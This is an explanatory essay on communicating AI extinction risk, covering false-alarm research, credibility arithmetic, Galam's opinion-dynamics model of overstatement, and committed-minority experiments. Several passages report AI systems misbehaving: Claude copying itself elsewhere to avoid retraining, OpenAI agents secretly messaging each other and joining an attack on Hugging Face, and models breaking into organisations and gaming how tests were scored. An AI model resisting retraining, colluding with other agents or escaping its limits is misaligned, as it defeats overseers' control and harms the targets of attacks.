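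Researchers know more about false alarms from weather forecasts. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people repeatedly decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice, given a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice on what to do. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), false alarms made the 354 participants moderately less willing to follow later advice. People were more likely to trust and follow a warning when it included a probability.

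*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) looked more closely at why probabilities might help. In its main study, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could risk losing 100 tokens or pay a fee to avoid it. When the fee was 75 tokens, paying was worthwhile only if the chance of a loss was above 75%. The chance averaged 50%, so taking the risk was the sensible default. Before each round, some students saw only the probability of a loss, some only a recommendation, some both and some neither.

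Recommendations were better at keeping students to their usual choice when it was right, while probabilities were better at getting them to abandon it when they should. False alarms weakened flat recommendations to change course more, because these didn't indicate that the loss might not happen. Students who saw both the probability and the recommendation got most of the benefit of each. A call to pause AI development also asks people to abandon their usual course and give something up for safety. These results suggest that someone making that call should state the probability along with the demand.

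Laboratory games give people dozens of rounds and immediate results. Real disasters are rarer, and studies of tornado warnings disagree about how much false alarms matter. Failing to warn can be worse for trust than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) gives the example of the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano. The feared eruption never came, and people later judged the evacuation justified. Officials who gave no warning before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Ontake in Japan faced lasting criticism. According to the paper, people stop complying with alerts most readily when they take them for yes-or-no predictions.

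A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail in 2000. Governments spent billions on repairs, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the problem had been imaginary. If new safety rules prevent an AI disaster, the public may likewise conclude that the people who demanded them had warned about an imaginary danger.

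### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At a *New York Times* event in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. Companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending, he said, and people were starting to discount the predictions.

A prediction fails when the event it specifies has not happened by the date it gives. Most of the best-known warnings of 2023 are not failed predictions in this sense. The Statement on AI Risk, the open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* give no date. The six months in the letter were the length of the pause, though some people misread them as a countdown to disaster. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton did give dates, but they have not passed. He said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, which means between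 2028 and 2043. Critics also bring up the older case of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019. OpenAI said it was worried about misuse such as misinformation and did not predict a catastrophe, though some people suspect that companies issue such warnings as marketing.

Other warnings are conditional. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" can turn out false only after somebody has built a superintelligence, so three years without a disaster from weaker systems are hardly evidence against it. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to say when he expects the disaster. This may be honest, since someone can know that a bridge is unsafe without knowing when it will collapse. But it also means that no uneventful year counts against his warning, and critics are right to be wary of claims like that.

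Some advocates have risked their credibility by setting a low threshold for existential risk. In 2023, the Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict requirements for models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released models above that level. The Future Society was proposing regulation rather than making a prediction, but anyone who remembers the proposal will notice that those models did not cause an existential catastrophe.

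Warnings can also exaggerate by omission. In late 2024, researchers published an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, told that it would be retrained to behave worse, sometimes tried to copy itself elsewhere. A popular social media account said that Claude had tried to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and that readers and everyone they loved might soon be dead. One of the researchers complained that the post implied the model had tried to escape in the real world. Defenders called it a fair summary. Each statement in the post was roughly true, but it left out that the researchers had set up the situation, which most readers would want to know.

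*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in 2025, is probably the warning most exposed to this charge now. In one of its endings, AI kills nearly everyone. *AI 2027* describes one way things could go and did not claim certainty about the dates. But because the year is in the title, many people will see it as a failed prediction if 2027 passes without a catastrophe.

The break-ins of 2026 have made it harder to call every warning about losing control of AI a false alarm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. People had warned for years that AI agents might get past the limits their developers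 set, and these agents did. A break-in at a software company is still far less serious than human extinction, and METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

The incidents could also lead to new accusations of crying wolf. Elliot Callender, the protest organiser, argued that a superhuman system would have to break out only once. A listener who forgets the word "superhuman" can now point out that AI systems have already broken out several times and everyone survived. Speakers who mention the break-ins could prevent this by explaining what those agents could not do.

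Roose's claim that people are discounting the warnings is about how audiences react, so the record of predictions can't show whether it is true. A listener who heard "AI could kill everyone" and assumed it meant soon may feel misled even if nobody gave a date. No experiment seems to have measured whether reminding people of old AI warnings makes them doubt new ones.

### One belief in three wordings

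Suppose a researcher believes there is a 25% chance that an AI system will cause a disaster that kills more than a thousand people by the end of 2030. She could say any of these on the radio:

- Vague: "AI could cause some serious accidents, but there's a lot of uncertainty."
- Blunt: "I think there's a one in four chance that an AI system kills more than a thousand people by the end of 2030."
- Inflated: "An AI system will kill more than a thousand people by the end of 2030."

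A listener starts out thinking that the chance is 10%, and that there is a 50% chance the researcher knows her subject. He takes her "will" to mean 95%, and he accepts that number if she knows her subject. If she doesn't, he keeps his 10%. His new estimate is the average of the two, weighted by his trust in her, so the blunt statement raises it to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 10 = 52.5%.

If there has been no disaster by the end of 2030, he compares how likely that was if she knew her subject with how likely it was if she didn't. With the blunt statement, the chances were 75% and 90%, so his trust falls from 50% to 75/(75 + 90), or 45%. With the inflated statement, they were 5% and 90%, so his trust falls from 50% to 5/(5 + 90), or 5%. The last column assumes that there was no disaster and that she then makes the same statement about the next few years.

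| Wording | His estimate now | Trust in 2031, no disaster | Trust in 2031, disaster | His estimate after a second warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Blunt | 17.5% | 45% | 71% | 16.8% |
| Inflated | 52.5% | 5% | 90% | 14.5% |

The inflated statement is by far the most persuasive at first. Even if its extremity immediately made him trust her less, his trust would have to drop below 9% before the blunt statement worked better. If a disaster happens, the inflated statement also raises his trust in her the most. But she thinks there is a 75% chance that no disaster will happen, and in that case her second warning moves him less than a second blunt one would. The vague statement gives him nothing to check and no reason to change his mind, and the experiments on uncertainty suggest that it would also lower his trust in her somewhat.

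The numbers are invented, and real listeners are less careful than this one. Many would have forgotten the broadcast by 2031, so the inflated statement would not have hurt her credibility with them. Political opponents and journalists keep better records, so it is more likely to hurt her credibility if she is well known.

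## The model in which overstated claims win public debates

The side that exaggerates could win a public debate even if some listeners notice and stop believing it, because people also take their opinions from one another. The French physicist Serge Galam made this argument in *Public debates driven by incomplete scientific data* (2010), which discusses evolution, global warming and the H1N1 flu pandemic. He thought the data on these subjects were too incomplete for anyone to claim certainty. He argued that a speaker who says the evidence points one way but isn't conclusive will lose such a debate to one who claims proof. Galam thought overstating a case was necessary to win but didn't guarantee it, because the other side can overstate too.

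The data on whether AI could wipe out humanity are incomplete. If Galam is right, people who admit they are unsure will lose the public debate to whoever sounds certain, whether that is MIRI or an executive who says there is nothing to fear.

He based the argument on an opinion-dynamics model, which describes mathematically how opinions in a population change as people influence one another. The model is simple enough to work through by hand.

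### One round of discussion

Everyone in the model holds one of two views, A or B. For AI, A is the view that it threatens human extinction and B is the view that it does not. Most people are floaters, who hold a view but may change it. The rest are inflexibles, who argue for their view and never change it. In each round, everyone joins a new random group of three for a discussion, after which the floaters adopt whichever view had the majority in their group.

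Suppose 40% of people hold A, 15% of the whole population are inflexible about A, and nobody is inflexible about B. The table shows which groups form and how much each adds to A's support.

| Group before the discussion | Share of groups | Group afterwards | Added to A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A | 6.4% | Three A | 6.4% |
| Two A, one B | 28.8% | Three A | 28.8% |
| One A (inflexible), two B | 16.2% | One A, two B | 5.4% |
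| One A (floater), two B | 27.0% | Three B | 0 |
| Three B | 21.6% | Three B | 0 |

After one round, A has 40.6% support. If all its supporters had been floaters, each one who faced two B holders would have switched to B, and A would have fallen to 35.2%.

For the general formula, let *p* be the share of people who hold A, including its inflexibles, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of the population who are inflexible about A and about B. A random group contains three A holders with probability *p*³ and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If everyone were a floater, A's new share would be the sum of these, 3*p*² − 2*p*³. But an inflexible A holder who meets two B holders stays with A, which adds *a*(1 − *p*)². Likewise, an inflexible B holder who meets two A holders stays with B, which subtracts *bp*². The new share is therefore

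*p*′ = −2*p*³ + (3 + *a* − *b*)*p*² − 2*ap* + *a*

Galam had published this formula three years earlier with Frans Jacobs, in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (2007). With no inflexibles, whichever view starts with more than half the population wins. A view that starts at 45% drops to 17% after five rounds and disappears after eight.

### Inflexibles on one side only

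Support stops changing when *p*′ equals *p*. If B has no inflexibles, one solution is *p* = 1, where everyone holds A. The other two are

*p* = (1 + *a* ± √(1 − 6*a* + *a*²)) / 4

With *a* at 15%, the square root is 0.35 and the solutions are 20% and 37.5%. The higher one is a tipping point. If A's share starts at 30%, it falls to 29% after one round and keeps falling until it settles at 20%. If it starts at 40%, it rises slowly at first, passes 50% in the seventh round and eventually reaches 100%. A can therefore win from well below 50%, because its inflexibles keep their position when their group outvotes them, whereas B's supporters change sides.

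As *a* grows, the two solutions move towards each other. They meet when 1 − 6*a* + *a*² is zero, at *a* = 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Above that level the only remaining solution is *p* = 1, so A wins even if its inflexibles are its only initial supporters.

Winning can take a long time, though. Galam and Jacobs calculate that if 20% of people are inflexible about A and nobody else supports it, A passes half the population in the fifteenth round. A round could represent anything from a few days to two weeks, according to *The physics of public opinion* (Brazil, 2020), so this might take between two and seven months. It takes even longer if the inflexible share is closer to 17.2%. Galam points out that support may barely change for many rounds near such a threshold. Several polls in a row would then seem to show a settled majority for B, until A suddenly overtook it.

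### Opponents and backlash

B's supporters can be inflexible too. The table shows how many inflexibles A needs, as a share of the population, to be sure of winning whatever its initial support. Galam and Jacobs give the figures for when B's inflexibles make up 0, 15 and 25% of the population, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Inflexible about B | Inflexibles A needs | Lead A needs |
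|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.2% | 17.2 points |
| 5% | 18.1% | 13.1 points |
| 10% | 19.2% | 9.2 points |
| 15% | 20.5% | 5.5 points |
| 20% | 22.2% | 2.2 points |
| 25% | just over 25% | any lead |

Once 25% of people are inflexible supporters of B, the side with more inflexibles always wins, whatever the floaters thought at the start. If 26% of people are inflexible supporters of A and 25% are inflexible supporters of B, A ends up with about 59% of the population. If both sides have the same share of inflexibles, and that share is at least 25%, opinion settles at half and half.

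Galam uses these results to compare two strategies for a view that has minority support, with 15% of the population inflexible on each side. It could persuade floaters until it had more than half. Or it could raise its inflexibles to 21%, and it would eventually win more than 80% even if all its other supporters left in the meantime. He suggests that the second strategy may be more convenient, although he accepts that creating an inflexible takes much more effort than persuading a floater. The second strategy is also slow. According to the formula, A would need 58 rounds to reach a majority, which is more than a year at one round per week.

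An overstated claim might also make some opponents inflexible, for example because they feel manipulated. The effect of this backlash depends on how many people are inflexible about A. If 25% are, A still wins from any initial level of support, even after 20% become inflexible about B. But if only 18% are inflexible about A, which guarantees a win when nobody is inflexible about B, a backlash that makes 10% inflexible about B removes that guarantee. Support for A then settles at 26% unless it starts above 39%.

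A backlash can do even more harm to a view that was already winning. Suppose 55% of people hold A and nobody is inflexible, so A would win without any overstatement. A campaign of alarming claims then makes 5% of the population inflexible about A and 15% inflexible about B. That raises A's tipping point to 59%, and its support falls from 55% to about 5%, almost all of it from people the campaign made inflexible.

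If a claim makes equal numbers of people inflexible on both sides, the tipping point is 50%, the same as if nobody were inflexible. An advocate using the model to justify an overstated claim would therefore need to know how many opponents the claim makes inflexible for each supporter. Galam's papers do not measure this ratio.

### From the model to the advice

The full argument for overstating a case has five premises:

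1. People change their views by talking in small groups and following the majority.
2. Given enough of a lead in inflexibles, a view wins whatever the floaters think at first.
3. Claims of proof make some listeners inflexible, while measured claims do not.
4. Claims of proof harden fewer opponents than supporters.
5. No discovery turns the new inflexibles back into floaters before their side has won.

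If all of these are true, a side that cares only about winning should overstate its case. But the equations show only that the side with more inflexibles wins, and only if people follow the majority in random groups. The values of *a* and *b* are inputs, so the formula gives the same answer whether people became inflexible because of a lie, a careful argument, a religious belief or the loss of a job.

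### Whether overstatement makes people inflexible

Galam explains the supposed link in a companion paper, *Collective beliefs and individual stubbornness in the dynamics of public debates* (2010). When people hear that science has proved one side right, some believe it and consider the matter settled. After that, no argument from a friend can change their minds. This explanation is plausible, but he offers no data on how many people react this way, how long it lasts or whether a measured claim would have had the same effect.

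In a 2012 post summarising his argument, *is it necessary to lie to win a controversial public debate*, the climate scientist Judith Curry reports that he attributes inflexibility to lies when the data are incomplete, but to conviction in politics, to strength of belief in religion, and elsewhere to personal interests such as funding, a career or fear. The debate over AI is political as well as scientific. If conviction can also make people inflexible in this debate, a speaker like Soares, who says bluntly what he believes, might create as many inflexibles as one who exaggerates. The model would then favour conviction over hedging, but would not give anyone a reason to lie.

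Being inflexible is also different from holding an extreme view. A father who will never give up his demand for safety tests on his children's chatbots is inflexible, even though the policy he wants is limited. In the model, he helps his side more than a student who posts for a month about the end of the world and then loses interest, because the student was a floater despite holding an extreme view.

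The experiments on certainty and trust only partly support the premise. Confidence helped advisers whose accuracy was hard to check, but putting a range around a figure reduced trust very little, so an honest speaker may be at less of a disadvantage than Galam assumes. None of these experiments tested whether participants would keep their view when two friends disagreed with them.

In a direct test, researchers would give some people an overstated claim and others a measured version of it. Each participant would then discuss their claim with two people who disagreed, and again some months later. The researchers would have to count how many supporters and how many opponents in each group kept their view.

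### Stubbornness that grows and fades

The original model fixes the number of inflexibles at the start, but people can become more or less stubborn over time. In *The building up of individual inflexibility in opinion dynamics* (2012), André Martins and Galam gave each of 10,000 simulated people a strength of opinion. An ordinary person would change sides after one discussion went against them, while a stubborn one would hold out for about 50. Being in the majority made people surer of their view.

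In one simulation, 30% of people supported A, and 60% of these supporters were stubborn. The stubborn supporters made up 18% of the population, enough to guarantee victory in the original model, but here the majority slowly won them over. When 95% of A's supporters were stubborn, they held out and grew surer of their view, but they did not convert the majority. Ordinary B supporters had spent the debate agreeing with one another and had become about as stubborn as the people trying to convert them.

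If a group repeated its discussion up to five or nine times before giving up, a stubborn minority could once again convert everyone. It could do so even in short discussions if people left out their own opinion when working out what the majority thought. Martins and Galam conclude that the main result survives, at least qualitatively. But it survives best among people who keep arguing until they agree, and people who disagree about AI in casual conversation can stop before then.

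Galam later worked with Taksu Cheon on a version that comes closer to modelling a backlash. *Dynamical Galam model* (Cheon and Galam, 2018) assumes that a view gains inflexibles whenever a group's majority goes against it and loses some whenever the majority favours it. Neither view wins completely. Depending on how quickly people become inflexible and then flexible again, either one view keeps a majority of roughly two to one or the two views take turns in the majority.

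If opinion on AI works like this, a successful warning campaign would harden the sceptics and make worried people complacent, and the majority it won might not last. Cheon and Galam say that their model is far from suitable for analysing real political data, so it cannot show how long such a majority would last. Other modellers have added different kinds of resistance. For example, *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a version with "balancers", sceptics who oppose stubborn opinions.

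### Real groups and more than two views

The 17.2% threshold holds only for groups of three. In a pair, neither person can outvote the other. In the companion paper, Galam assumes that when two floaters disagree, one persuades the other, and that a floater who disagrees with an inflexible may give in. If neither view has an advantage in these disagreements, A's final share is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of the population who are inflexible supporters of A and B. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, A ends up with a third of the population, whatever its initial support. If B has no inflexibles, even a tiny number of inflexibles on A's side would eventually convert everyone.

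When a group of four splits two against two, Galam assumes that people fall back on the status quo or a shared prejudice. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) explains that the 50% tipping point then splits into two, one above 50% and one below. Brazil puts the lower one at just above 23%, so a view that benefits from the prejudice can win from that level of support without any inflexibles. To apply the model literally, an advocate would need to know how many people usually talk about AI at once and which way they lean when they can't decide.

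It is also unclear whether people follow the majority on scientific questions. Brazil describes a study in which the psychologist Mirta Galesic and the physicist Daniel Stein used survey data from 80 students in a dormitory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A majority rule best explained changes in habits such as exercising or eating salad. On scientific questions, the students were more likely to follow someone they considered an expert.

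Eighty students are a small and unusual sample, but the result is directly relevant to Galam's argument because all his examples are scientific debates. If people follow experts, one trusted scientist helps a campaign more than several stubborn friends do, and if she loses her reputation by exaggerating, the damage is greater than Galam's model accounts for.

Random groups also make inflexibles more effective than they are likely to be in practice. Inflexibles win converts only when they meet people who disagree with them, and real campaigners spend much of their time with other campaigners on the same side.

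The two-sided choice is a bigger problem for AI. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 15% and wants inspections could count as a supporter of either view, depending on how a pollster words the question. The model also leaves out how plausible a claim is. A floater in a group with two A supporters adopts A, whether A means "AI could get out of control" or "AI will kill everyone by 2030". In a bounded-confidence model, people ignore claims too far from their own view. If extreme claims put off even some floaters, overstating has a drawback that Galam's formula doesn't include.

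### When new evidence arrives

Galam acknowledges that the media and new information also influence real debates. In the companion paper, he assumes that they affect opinion only before the discussions begin, and then leaves them out. But he notes that new findings can turn inflexibles back into floaters.

Galam thought this had happened to climate campaigners. In early 2010, critics found errors in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), including a false claim that Himalayan glaciers were likely to disappear by 2035. He says the discovery shook public confidence and connects it with a fall in public support for the panel's position. If he is right about the cause, a single overstated claim helped undo some of the commitment that overstatement is supposed to create.

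The timing of such a discovery matters in the model, because exaggeration helps a side win if nobody exposes it for long enough. Suppose again that 20% of people are inflexible supporters of A, that A has no other supporters and that B has no inflexibles. After five rounds, A has 30% support. If one of its main claims then turns out to be false, and a quarter of its inflexibles become floaters, A falls back to 20%. If the same discovery comes after ten rounds, A already has 38%, just above the new tipping point, and it is too late to stop A from winning.

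Overstated claims about AI may soon be exposed, since companies release new systems every few months. News can also help people who issue warnings, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Either kind of news could matter more than several rounds of conversation.

### Climate, evolution and flu

Galam's climate example depends on his claim that there is no scientific proof that humans cause global warming. He made this claim in a 2007 essay, *Global Warming*, where he also compared calls to cut emissions to ancient sacrifices meant to calm an angry nature. But scientists have established that humans are causing the warming, chiefly by burning fossil fuels. In 2010 he also referred to recent "ongoing global cooling", but the planet has warmed considerably since then.

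Galam says climate campaigners won by presenting an unproven claim as proven, but their central claim was correct and well supported. The public may have come to believe it because of the evidence, so his example does not show that overstatement beats evidence. He also cites no survey to support his assertion that only the campaigners' side had inflexibles. Many people who reject human-caused warming also hold their view stubbornly.

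In the same essay, he objected to the IPCC's statement that it was 90% certain. He argued that probabilities apply to events that happen many times, and there is only one Earth. This objection would rule out any estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, even a modest one.

The evolution example has a similar weakness. Galam argues that biologists defeated Intelligent Design, a form of creationism presented as science, partly because they claimed that Darwin's theory had been proved. But evolution is among the best-supported theories in science, so calling it established is hardly an overstatement. He also describes inflexibles on both sides, and infers from the biologists' larger share of public support that they had more of them. That inference assumes the model is correct, so it cannot be evidence for the model. A judge settled the legal dispute in 2005 after hearing both sides in court,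 a process very different from the random conversations in the model.

His third example even suggests that people can win without overstating. In 2009 the French government ordered more than 90 million doses of H1N1 vaccine, but only about six million people took it. According to Galam, the few inflexibles mostly opposed vaccination, and they strengthened a majority that was already reluctant. He thinks they acted from conviction, but he also says that the opponents did not tell people to refuse the vaccine. They said it was an individual choice and cast doubt on its benefits.

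### Predictions and criticism

Galam has a reputation for predicting political surprises. In *Sociophysics* (2008), he lists several successes, including the French vote against a European constitution in 2005. Brazil reports that before the 2016 election he also suggested that Donald Trump could become president. He later wrongly predicted that Trump would win again in 2020.

These forecasts provide little evidence on whether overstated claims win. The predictions for 2005 and 2016 depended on how shared beliefs or prejudices break ties in evenly split groups, so neither tested whether a claim of proof makes people inflexible. A few correct predictions in contests with two likely outcomes would also be weak evidence for any model.

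The physicist Pablo Jensen, who has worked on similar models, argues in *The politics of physicists' social models* (2019) that such models can correct our intuitions but teach us little about real societies. He reasons that people, unlike atoms, change depending on whom they interact with. He adds that social data are so noisy that several models with different mechanisms can fit them equally well.

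By Jensen's standard, Galam's model is still useful. It shows that a view can win a debate without having the most support at the start or the better evidence. An advocate therefore can't assume that a majority who are mildly worried about AI will prevail over a smaller group who are certain there is no danger. But the model can't establish that 17.2% is the right target, or that exaggeration is the way to reach it.

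### Galam's caveats and his other conclusion

In the 2010 paper on incomplete data, Galam warns that models only approximate reality and that forgetting this can mislead policymakers. He does not claim to have proved the model right, and he calls for work with social scientists who do experiments. The companion paper acknowledges that overstating arguments to create inflexibles raises ethical questions. In *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025), Galam worries that a model like his could help people manipulate public opinion.

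He also offers an alternative to the cynical advice. If stubbornness decides public debates, perhaps policy makers should give public opinion less weight. That would remove much of the reward for exaggerating, because a campaign could win over the public and still not get its law. But officials would then have to rely more on experts, and many leading AI experts work for the companies the law would regulate.

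## How committed minorities spread a view through networks

In Galam's model, a stubborn minority of about 17% can convert everyone else if nobody on the other side is equally stubborn. Psychologists have placed stubborn minorities in real groups since the 1960s and found a much weaker effect.

### Blue slides and green answers

In 1969, the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues asked groups of six people to name the colours of 36 slides, all of them shades of blue. Two members of each group were secretly working for the researchers. In some groups this pair called every slide green, and in others they called 24 slides green and 12 blue. *Moscovici et al 1969*, a teaching summary of the study, reports that the real participants said "green" 8.42% of the time (about three slides each) when the pair was consistent, but only 1.25% of the time when it was inconsistent.

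The inconsistent pair said "green" two thirds as often as the consistent pair. If repetition alone had caused the effect, they should have had about two thirds of the consistent pair's influence, but they had about a seventh. Moscovici concluded that minorities win people over by behaving consistently. People who hear the same odd answer every time may start to wonder what the speaker can see, but a speaker who keeps switching answers just seems unsure.

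Both pairs made the same claim and differed only in how consistently they made it, so this result is not evidence for extreme messages. A researcher can be both measured and consistent by saying for ten years that the risk of extinction is about 10% and asking for the same inspections each time. A campaigner who says in March that everyone will die and in April that the real problem is chatbots is extreme but inconsistent. A movement can also look inconsistent if its members give different estimates, such as 5%, 25% and 95%, even if no member ever changes theirs.

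A consistent minority can also become too rigid to persuade others. Save My Exams' student notes, *AQA A Level Psychology*, describe a 1986 study by Nemeth in which groups discussed compensation for people injured in an accident. A minority that refused to consider anything but a low payment had little or no effect, while a minority that was willing to compromise got others to compromise too. Student notes are a weak source, but if the finding is right, advocates might do best to keep repeating the same view of the danger while negotiating over what to do about it.

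### What people say in private

Moscovici's team also gave participants a colour discrimination test and concluded that the consistent pair had changed how people saw the slides as well as what they called them. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) looked for further evidence in after-images, the complementary colours people see on a white screen after staring at a coloured slide. Participants' after-images shifted when they thought the person calling the slides green belonged to a minority, and the shift was larger after that person had left.

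Other researchers failed to replicate this. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* describes an attempt with a less ambiguous colour, in which after-images shifted regardless of whether the other person represented a minority or a majority. The shift may have occurred because people looked harder at the slide after hearing a strange answer.

There is better evidence that minorities change opinions in private. In 1994, Wendy Wood and others combined 97 experiments on minority influence. Minorities had the most effect when people answered privately, on a question related to the one the minority had argued about, and the least when people had to agree with the minority openly. In *Minority influence and social categorization*, Robin Martin found that minorities from a person's own group had more influence on public answers, but outsiders could have as much or more influence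 in private. This would fit the members of Congress who praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book privately but would not endorse it. It also suggests that a worried engineer could get colleagues to speak up more easily than a protester outside the building could.

But the people who warn about AI are an unusual minority. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, point out that researchers often define minorities as people with no special competence or status, to distinguish them from experts and political leaders. Some of the best-known people who warn about extinction run AI companies or have won major scientific prizes. Listeners may defer to their expertise, an effect these experiments leave out.

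### A model with a threshold near 10%

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, asked how large a minority must be to convert a whole population. In their model, a few committed people hold view A and never change, while everyone else starts with view B. In each conversation, a speaker voices one view to a listener, choosing at random if the speaker holds both. If the listener already holds that view, alone or alongside the other, both people keep only that view. Otherwise, the listener adds it and holds both.

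Suppose a teacher thinks AI is no threat to humanity and hears the opposite from a committed neighbour. She now holds both views. If the next person she listens to also warns her, she gives up her old view, but if that person reassures her, she goes back to thinking AI is no threat. With 10% of people committed, the chance of hearing two warnings in a row is at first only 1%. But people who hold both views voice the warning half the time, so each of them makes others more likely to hear it.

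The threshold is a committed minority of 9.79% of the population. Just below it, opinion settles with about 65% of people holding only the old view, 16% holding both, and 10% won over but still able to switch back. Just above it, everybody converts. Below the threshold, doubling the population roughly squares the time the minority needs, so in a large country it would in effect never win. Above the threshold, doubling the population adds only a fixed amount of time.

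Small changes to the rule change the threshold. It falls to about 7% when only the listener updates after a conversation, as in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). If some people are more committed than others, the threshold can lie anywhere from 10% to 40%, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017).

Xie and colleagues say that their model suits opinions that people can easily change. They also mention that the American civil-rights movement began shortly after the African-American share of the population passed 10%. This example is weak, because belonging to a group is different from being committed to a campaign, and the share had been above 10% throughout the nineteenth century.

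### An experiment with a threshold near 25%

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on people. They recruited 194 participants online and split them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed them a picture of a face, the same one every time. Each person typed a name for it, and both gained 10 cents if the names matched or lost 10 cents if they didn't. People saw only their partner's answer, but every group soon settled on one name.

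Then the researchers' confederates, whom nobody could tell apart from ordinary participants, all began typing a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most participants adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. Two of the groups differed by just one confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

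Centola and colleagues explain this with a rule based on memory. Each person remembers the last 12 names they heard and types the most common one. This predicts about 80% of participants' choices. To see where the threshold comes from, let *C* be the committed share of the population and *q* the share of all answers that are the new name. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that the new name makes up most of 12 random answers, with a coin toss for ties. Once everyone's memory has refreshed, the new share is

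*q*′ = *C* + (1 − *C*)*F*(*q*)

With 20% committed, the new name rises from 20% of answers to about 21% and stops, because almost nobody hears it seven times out of 12. With 25% committed, it rises slowly from 25% to 27.6%, 29% and 30.1%, then spreads quickly to everyone after passing about a third. The formula gives a threshold of 24.2%, the same as in Centola and colleagues' simulations.

The threshold is higher when people remember more names, because a chance run of the new name is less likely to fill a longer memory. The table's figure for 25 names comes from *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), and its other memory figures come from Centola and colleagues.

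| How people update | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|
| Keep a view on hearing it again, listener only | about 7% |
| Keep a view on hearing it again, both people | 9.8% |
| Most common of the last 4 names | just over 10% |
| Most common of the last 12 names | 24.2% |
| Most common of the last 25 names | about 31% |
| Most common of the last 100 names | 40% |

The figures of 10% and 25% don't really contradict each other, because two conversations can change a person's mind in Xie and colleagues' model, while people in the experiment behaved as if they were weighing about a dozen.

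### How far the 25% figure has held up

Ten small groups are not much evidence, and Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be universal. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) still gives 20 to 30% as typical for social conventions, but adds that the threshold depends on how people are connected and how they think. A wider review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), found estimates from 3.5% to 40%. The 3.5% comes from research on mass protest and refers to the share of people taking part in a campaign, so it isn't comparable with the share who hold a view.

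Researchers have also run a version of the naming game with AI language models in place of people. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that committed minorities could change the convention in these groups too, but that some names took a larger minority to displace than others. Groups of one model, Llama 3.1, abandoned a weak name without any committed minority. The result may not apply to people, but it suggests that what a minority proposes can matter as much as its size.

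Centola and colleagues tested this kind of preference in simulations. If people like the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% can win. If they like the old one twice as much, the minority would need to be roughly 40%, by the formula above. Many people would rather believe that AI is safe, or at least that it will not kill them, so someone warning about extinction is probably closer to the second case.

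### Agreeing on a name and believing a warning

No name for a face in a photograph is more correct than another, and participants earned 10 cents for agreeing on one. Switching to the new name therefore made financial sense and didn't require a change of belief. A claim about extinction, however, is true or false whatever other people say, and listeners aren't paid to agree with it.

Moscovici's experiment shows how much this matters. His confederates made up a third of each group, well above either threshold, yet only 8% of the other participants' answers agreed with theirs. Those participants could see that the slides were blue and had no financial reason to match anyone. Opinion on AI risk falls somewhere between the two experiments. People can't check the chance of extinction by looking, but they have their own ideas about it and may know experts they trust.

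The naming game may be a better guide to what people are willing to say than to what they believe. In an office where nobody mentions extinction, an engineer who brings it up risks looking foolish, but the risk shrinks as more colleagues bring it up too. A committed quarter of the office might make the subject respectable without convincing anyone who wasn't already worried.

A committed minority can reach these thresholds more easily in a small group. A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people, far more committed supporters than any AI campaign has, while a quarter of a 20-person research team is five people. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that everyone in the population is about equally likely to talk to everyone else, which is roughly true of a team but plainly not of a country. A view can spread from one team to another only through the links between them.

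### Needing to hear it from two people

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish two ways things spread. In a simple contagion, contact with one source is enough, as when a person catches a cold from a friend or learns a football score from a stranger. In a complex contagion, a person needs contact with at least two different sources, so hearing from the same friend repeatedly is not enough.

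"Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties" gives several reasons why people might need more than one source before they accept an idea or join a movement. A surprising story is more credible when several people tell it, because it is less likely to be made up. Joining a movement seems more legitimate when friends have already joined. Some actions are risky or pointless until others take part. Crowds can also heighten emotion. A warning that AI could end humanity is surprising, and an employee who repeats it in public may face consequences at work, so at least the first three reasons could apply.

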